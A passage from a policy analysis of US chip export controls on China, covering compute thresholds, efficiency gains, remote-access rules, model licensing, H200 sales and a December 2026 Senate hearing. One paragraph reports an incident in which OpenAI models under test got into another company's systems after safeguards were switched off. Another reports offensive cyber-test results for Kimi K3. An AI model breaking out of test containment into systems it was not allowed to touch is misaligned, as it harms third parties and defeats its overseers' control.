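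At that rate, a model that takes 30,000 chips to train today would take 5,000 a year from now, about 830 in two years and about 140 in three, with the same 96 days of training. Smugglers could supply 830 chips. China's National University of Defense Technology could also have bought that many, since the $55 million in its largest recorded contract would pay for roughly 1,800 restricted chips.

The estimate may be too high or too low. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the methods and data publicly available in each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient, or about 1.9 times per year. At that rate, the number of chips needed would fall from 30,000 to only about 8,500 in two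 years. But their largest training runs used 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth as many as the run in the example, and they did not include reinforcement learning.

Other evidence suggests that progress has accelerated. OpenAI has published its models' pretraining loss on a sample of its own code. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it has been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. That could reflect more chips as well as better methods. Improvement on tests of what the models can do has not sped up as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and researchers disagree on why.

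In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that its training runs were smaller than outsiders had assumed. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He said that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent gains. The disclosure is slightly awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive calls chips the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI and wants to keep them from China. It also promotes the company to customers and investors as getting more out of its chips than they thought.

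Reinforcement learning may explain part of the gap between compute and ability. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability, according to Radar Digital. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. A regulator who looked only at pretraining would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3. Reinforcement learning also requires chips, but a group can apply it to a published model without doing the pretraining itself.

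Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that rules for large developers start at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, according to remarks by its co-founder Sam McCandlish reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said the higher threshold alone could miss some capable models, and that regulators should also look at what a model can do. At 10^25 operations, 3,000 chips would finish the example run in 96 days, so an inspector would have to watch clusters a tenth of the size, of which there are many more.

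LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable. He supposed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods discovered since are about three times as efficient. On those assumptions, matching it now would still take about 10^26 operations, which is again 30,000 chips for 96 days. Both of his numbers are guesses, but he is right that Anthropic's statement does not give the amount of compute needed for the most dangerous abilities.

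Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Even if algorithms have driven recent progress, researchers need chips to find better ones, because they test many ideas on smaller models and most of the ideas fail. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes in its forecasts that investment in compute also produces better algorithms. If this is right, a country with few chips will have smaller training runs and will also discover better algorithms more slowly. It can avoid some of that delay by reading what other countries' researchers publish.

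### Licensing the model instead of the chip

If software drives much of the progress, a government could try to control the software. The United States tried this in June 2026 with an order that led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States, though the Commerce Department authorised release to certain trusted partners.

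The order showed that a government can cut off access to a hosted model within days, much faster than a chip embargo takes effect. It also hit friendly countries hardest. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied states lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. The government later reversed the ban on Fable 5, and Anthropic has since released a successor, Fable 5.2.

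A licence works only on a model that the developer still controls. Moonshot released Kimi K3 about five weeks after the order, and no American licence applied to it. British and American government testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. However, it was considerably weaker than the best closed models. On a 32-step simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished in one of ten attempts, while the strongest of them finished in six or seven. It did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in with any of 41 recent browser flaws, while the best closed models did so with about twenty on average.

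Those gaps are roughly what a hostile user loses when the strongest models' weights stay secret. If someone stole the weights of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, the gaps would disappear, and neither a licence nor a chip ban would help much against a small attack.

Woodward and Rogoyski think governments pay too much attention to the terms on which developers release models and too little to how people use and contain them. They cite OpenAI's accident of July 2026, in which models under test got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They blame human failures, such as switching off safeguards and isolating the test poorly. Their argument is convincing for accidents, but a hostile state has no reason to contain a model it wants to use as a weapon.

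### Do better algorithms make chips matter less?

Chatham House argues that American policy rests on an outdated view of AI. In the Cold War, a country's computing capacity depended almost entirely on its hardware. Now developers can also make models better or cheaper through more efficient algorithms and better ways of running them. Chatham House's main example is DeepSeek, which it says produced a highly competitive model through careful memory management and artificially generated training data rather than the most advanced chips. It adds that the benefits of AI go to whoever gets it widely used, often with smaller models that do not need the best hardware.

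DeepSeek is only limited evidence that a capable model can be trained with few chips, because the company reportedly used a few thousand Nvidia H800s. Those were not the best chips available, but they were far more than a small group could easily collect. Widespread use of AI matters for economic growth, but it matters less for mass harm, which a single user with a very strong model might cause.

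Chatham House proposes adding other controls to export bans. Governments would set compute thresholds for training powerful models, check who uses the strongest systems through the cloud, and restrict what users can ask a model to do and how often. An adversary would find it harder to evade all of these than any one of them. But the user checks and usage restrictions work only while the model and the chips belong to a company that obeys the rules. They would not restrict someone who runs Kimi K3 on three private servers.

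There is also a reply to the claim that efficient algorithms make chips less important. What a developer can achieve depends on both:

effective compute = chips × speed × time × efficiency

If a new method raises efficiency sixfold, each chip does the work of six. A country with ten times as many chips as its rival still has ten times the effective compute, provided that both use the method. The advantage may even grow. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help more in large training runs than in small ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient.

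This reply defends the chip as a source of advantage over a rival. It does not help a government that wants to prevent anyone else from ever reaching a fixed level of danger, because the number of chips needed for that level keeps falling. For such a government, a shortage of chips buys time:

delay in years = log(ratio of chips) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a developer with a tenth as many chips as another reaches the same level about fifteen months later. At the 1.9-fold rate from Patel and Han's small models, the delay is more than three and a half years. Both figures assume the developer with fewer chips learns all the new methods as they appear.

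The delay has sometimes been much shorter. The simulated network that Kimi K3 finished once in July was probably The Last Ones, since both would take a human expert about twenty hours. No model had finished The Last Ones before April. If it was the same test, an open-weight Chinese model was about three months behind the first American success, though much less reliable. Three months gives defenders little time to repair flaws, and the NCSC's reports of old weaknesses show that they often leave known ones unrepaired.

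## Selling or withholding chips: how governments weigh the threat

A three-month lead is too short for most hospitals to repair their software, but a government that wants its own companies to stay ahead may still value it. American chip policy mainly pursues this kind of lead. Some rules on sales to China are meant to keep chips away from weapons designers, but most limit China's computing power relative to that of the United States, which is the fifth route, national strength.

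The rule for H200 sales is the clearest evidence that the US government treats chips differently from inherently dangerous weapons such as nerve gas. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets exporters send China at most half as much computing power in a given product as they have delivered to American customers. If American customers have received two million H200s, China may receive one million, and that limit rises as American deliveries rise.

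### 2022 and 2023: military reasons and a wider aim

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first controls on AI chips in October 2022, it gave mostly military reasons. It said China used advanced computing to produce weapons, plan military operations faster and commit human rights abuses. Those reasons fall under the second and third routes, weapons and military research.

Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in chips, but now "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Sullivan's reason fits the rule better, because the United States already had rules against selling to the Chinese military, and the new rule required a licence for every buyer in China, including hospitals and online shops.

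The 2022 rule covered only chips that were fast and had fast links to other chips. Nvidia then sold versions with slower links as the A800 and H800. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link test and relied on total processing performance (TPP) and performance per unit of chip area. This revision mostly addresses the fourth route, dangerous models, because large training runs need the fastest chips. It also addresses the fifth, because the same runs produce commercial models.

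According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS has used this series of rules to try to limit the compute that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, for civilian as well as military purposes, as part of an economic and military struggle.

### The diffusion rule and the H20

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to most of the world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips fairly freely, while most other countries each had a quota of 790 million TPP until 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. The framework also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, so it was the only rule in the series to address the fourth route by restricting models as well as chips.

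The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". It did not argue that chips or model weights had become safer. BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the control on weights, only in November 2026.

Policy on the H20, the weakened chip for China, changed even faster. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip there because buyers might use it in a supercomputer, a concern about the third and fourth routes. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. The government relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China.

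The H20 itself did not change during this time. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC in July that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". He also linked the decision to a deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed from China. Both reasons were about adding to American strength, whereas earlier rules had tried to hold back China's.

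### A quarter of the proceeds from the H200

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, and AMD the MI325X, to China in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds (JD Supra, 2026). He said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a ring accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A prosecutor in the case called the chips "the building blocks of AI superiority".

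BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that BIS now reviews applications to sell such chips to China case by case, where it previously applied a presumption of denial. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's advertised figures put the MI325X just under both limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000. Nvidia's B300 is far over the TPP limit, at about 56,000. BIS seems to have set the limits to fit the H200 and MI325X rather than worked out how fast a chip has to be before it is dangerous.

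The January rule's conditions address several routes. Sales to China must not delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for American customers. These conditions, like the cap of one half, protect the American lead. The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military users or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and that such users will not get remote access to them.

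Another condition applies if the buyer rents out its chips. Neither the buyer nor its customers may share model weights trained on those chips with anyone the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a cloud customer from publishing a model, since publishing gives the weights to everybody. But because the condition covers only cloud computing, a developer that buys H200s for its own use could apparently still publish a model, which the PLA could then download.

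BIS would find it hard to check most of these promises. An American laboratory has to test a sample from each batch, but it tests the chips' speed and memory and cannot find out how a customer in Hangzhou will use them. Once the chips have arrived, Washington's main penalty is to refuse the next order.

The 25 per cent payment is harder to explain as a security measure, because giving the US Treasury a quarter of a chip's price does not make the chip less useful to an enemy. The payment also needed an unusual legal route, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. Most H200s come from Taiwan, but the rule eases only exports from the United States, where the chips must be tested, so they enter the country first. The government appears to collect its share through the 25 per cent tariff of January 2026.

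The official reason for the sales was again national strength. In a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) press release, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent access abroad to chips it could not import. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A sale counted as an export only if hardware, software or controlled technology reached the foreign user.

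Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, seems to have taken advantage of this. In July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had used Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (ChinaTechNews, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). He also said it had acquired servers with those chips, and accused it of breaking export rules. In early November, Moonshot was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips at European cloud companies (Hess, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, 2026).

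The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access that month, which took effect on 19 November. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) According to the rule's text, as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), it will make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models. It therefore deals with the fourth and fifth routes.

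A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit in chips is:

chips = 12,000,000 ÷ TPP of one chip

That comes to about 757 H200s or 214 B300s. At the speeds typical of real training, 757 H200s would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 operations, but only 38 days for one of 10^24. They could also run 31 copies of Kimi K3. The limit therefore makes it much harder to train one of the largest models, but hardly any harder to adapt or run an existing one. A Chinese company could stay below the limit at each of several data centres, but the rule counts their chips together if the sites work as one system, which they would have to do for a big training run.

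Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Systems that recommend products or videos are also exempt from the limit on remote access. That exemption fits a rule about frontier models, but customers can use the same chips for either purpose, so someone will have to check how they are using them.

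The early effects are known mainly from reports about Moonshot. In the week of the announcement, it dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the late-November market price of $7.19 an hour, that money would rent about 2,400 B300s for a year, eleven times the limit. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to need a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

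These are forecasts from unnamed people, and a company that wants the rule relaxed or wants help from Beijing has reasons to sound worried. The dropped contract is better evidence, but Moonshot may have other sources of chips. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that documents obtained by Bloomberg indicate Moonshot signed a deal to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes this. If each server holds the usual eight chips, the deal covers 256 chips, about a tenth of what the Indonesian deal might have supplied.

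### The case for withholding

People who want to keep AI chips from China usually rely on three claims. The first is that nobody can separate military from civilian AI. The PLA's requests for tools based on DeepSeek's models are good evidence for this, although many of the tools were fairly ordinary software.

The second claim is that a lead in compute compounds. A company with more chips can train better models, earn more from them, buy more chips and run more experiments. At the Senate hearing in December 2026, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, took this view to its limit and said that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". Whether a lead grows depends on how fast each side adds chips:

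lead after n years = lead now × (A's yearly growth ÷ B's yearly growth)ⁿ

Suppose the United States has ten times as much compute as China. If American compute grows 2.5-fold a year and China's doubles, the lead will be about 24-fold after four years. If China's triples each year instead, the lead will shrink to less than fivefold. These hypothetical numbers show why the argument depends on controls on chipmaking machines as well as chips.

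Distillation can also erode the advantage of having more compute. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on answers from a more capable one, which saves much of the cost of training without them. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale to build Kimi K3. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, has fallen behind schedule on a model with about three trillion weights, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, according to one of The Business Times's sources. If so, some of the slowdown that people attribute to chip controls comes from OpenAI and Anthropic protecting their models.

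The last claim, that a seller cannot take chips back, is the easiest to accept. Moonshot lost the use of its Indonesian chips within days of a new rule. If it had bought the same chips and installed them in Beijing, the rule would not have affected them. Chips age quickly, which limits the damage from a mistaken sale, but a few years of use could still matter a great deal if AI keeps improving at its present rate.

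### The case for selling

The main argument for selling, which Lutnick put bluntly in his remark about addiction, is that Chinese programmers who write for Nvidia's CUDA software will keep needing Nvidia's chips, so the United States will keep some influence over them. Huang makes a similar argument. The PLA buyers who kept asking for A100s after the ban may be an example of this dependence.

But the argument assumes that Beijing will let the dependence continue. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. He blamed American policy, which was partly responsible, but Beijing had also told companies not to buy the H20 after Washington allowed its sale. Using dependence as leverage also gives the customer a reason to look for other suppliers. After the reversals of 2025, a Chinese company would be rash to plan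 on a steady supply from Nvidia.

A second argument is that sales to China pay for American research. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia took in $17 billion from China, about 13 per cent of its revenue, and spent $13 billion on research and development. If research spending followed revenue exactly, losing China would have cut it by about $1.7 billion. But Nvidia's other business grew so quickly that the company's revenue over the next nine months exceeded that of the whole of that financial year. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can also sell other customers many of the chips it withholds from China. The argument would be stronger if American customers stopped buying in a slump.

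The most serious argument against withholding chips is that it speeds up Chinese chipmaking. Fred Zhang makes a version of this argument, as do Horowitz and Kahn. China's government wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and set up a large investment fund for it in 2014. The controls did more to change private customers' minds. Companies such as Alibaba used to prefer Nvidia, but once they couldn't get enough of its chips, Huawei had buyers for everything it could make. Those orders pay for better chips and give engineers a reason to fix Huawei's software.

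Chinese chip output has grown, but it still falls short of what Chinese companies want in both quantity and quality. So the controls probably encourage Chinese chipmakers while leaving China with less computing power for some years. A government that expects AI to matter most in the next few years would accept that trade-off, but one planning for 2040 might not.

Selling H200s would win back some of those customers, which is why Beijing rations the chips. If Chinese officials approve only enough imports to cover what Huawei cannot supply, American sales would ease China's shortage without taking any orders from Huawei. That would be close to the worst outcome for Washington, and neither Lutnick nor Huang has a good answer to it.

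### Why Beijing objects to the controls and also limits purchases

China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November 2026, the day after BIS announced the remote-access rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Beijing has treated such controls as an attempt to hold back its economy, and the reasons the United States has stated give that view some support.

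China also restricts American chips. In 2023 it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, on security grounds. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had ordered new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Two months later, Beijing cleared some private purchases of the H200.

These positions are less contradictory than they look. China wants its companies to be free to buy American chips but able to manage without them. Its restrictions address the first route (tampering) and the fifth, since a country that depends on a rival for computing power is weaker. American officials would probably do much the same in China's position, and they have kept Huawei's equipment out of American telephone networks.

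China also restricts exports. In 2025 it began requiring licences to export several rare earths, which are used in motors, weapons and chipmaking machines. Lutnick linked the H20 to magnets, which suggests that the tactic worked. The link also weakens the American security argument, because a government that considered a chip too dangerous to export would presumably not trade it for magnets.

### Allies as suppliers and as customers

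The United States cannot keep advanced chips from China without help. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of advanced chipmaking machines in 2023, at some cost to their own companies, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of Nvidia's chips. These governments have accepted much of the American argument about China.

US partners and allies have been less willing to accept limits on themselves. The diffusion rule put Poland, Portugal and Switzerland in the second tier, and Morrison Foerster lists protests by partners and allies among the circumstances of its withdrawal. The November 2026 rule affects countries that had built data centres partly for Chinese customers. According to headlines in The Business Times, operators in Asia have since been sounding out American clients to replace the Chinese ones, and Malaysia plans to warn its data centres about blacklisted companies.

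Thailand is a US treaty ally, yet exporters now need a licence to send it advanced chips unless the customer is American. The US is worried that the chips will pass through Thailand to somebody else, not that Thailand wants to attack anyone. Under the rule, the US could also impose import restrictions and blacklisting in countries that tolerate evasion, according to Stan. For Thailand and Malaysia, the more immediate risk may be that the US cuts off their supply.

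### Which control fits which route

No single control works for all five routes.

| Route | Control that fits best | American example | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered hardware | The buyer's own purchasing rules | Exclusion of Huawei telecoms equipment | Buyers cannot easily detect tampering |
| Component of a weapon | End-user rules | Sanctions on Russian buyers | Resellers; modules are too slow for chip thresholds |
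| Military research and planning | End-user rules, including for remote users | Entity List; ban on military users of exported H200s | Small orders; published models |
| Training dangerous models | Performance thresholds and remote-access rules | The 2023 rule; the 12 million TPP limit | Training takes less compute each year |
| Running dangerous models | Controls on models | The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models | Published or stolen weights |
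| National strength | Quantity limits | The 50 per cent cap on H200 sales | Chinese production; smuggling |

Performance thresholds are a poor way to limit national strength, although the United States relied on them for that purpose until 2026. They restrict the performance of each chip but not the total computing power a country can buy. The 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies were waiting for in 2025 were slow chips, but together they would have had as much arithmetic performance as 194,000 H200s, and far more memory. A quantity limit addresses this directly, provided that officials can count the chips, which smuggling makes harder.

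### The Senate hearing of 3 December 2026

Estimates of the number of smuggled chips vary enormously. The largest current suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. At $30,000 each, $12 billion would buy 400,000 chips, but nobody has publicly shown how many, if any, went to China. News that Huang had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive turned the matter into a political scandal. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the remote-access rule the first policy response to the scandal.

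The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang on 3 December. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told Scott (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with export controls. Before the hearing, he had never acknowledged that people had smuggled the company's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of it.

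Both of his statements could be true, because a manufacturer can obey the law even if its customers' customers break it. The admission matters mainly because Nvidia can no longer dismiss smuggling as a rumour when it opposes tracking or stricter checks on buyers, though it doesn't show how much smuggling there is.

The two leading senators had different threats in mind. Scott spoke of winning a race and preserving American "dominance for generations to come", which is the fifth route. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had never met an American who wanted to let the Chinese military use American AI against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Her concern is closer to the second and third routes. Scott also complained about smuggling and remote access together, although many of the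 remote rentals had been lawful until two weeks earlier.

The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. He has more to explain about policy than Huang does, because his department licenses the exports and he argued publicly for selling the H20.

Congress may act before then through the annual defence bill. Apart from the Chip Security Act, it contains three main measures on chips for China:

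- The AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block sales of chips such as the H200, addresses the third and fifth routes.
- The MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment, answers the objection that withholding chips speeds up Chinese production, by making that production harder.
- The 18-month ban on Blackwell exports, together with compulsory licensing of remote access, addresses the fourth and fifth routes.

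The last of these would change less in practice than it seems. The administration already refuses to allow sales of Blackwell chips to Chinese companies, and a memo in May 2026 reaffirmed the policy. BIS already requires licences for large-scale remote access. But a department can withdraw its own rule, as it did with the diffusion rule, and a president can reverse a ban during trade talks, as Trump did with the H20. Putting both measures into law would make them much harder to bargain away.
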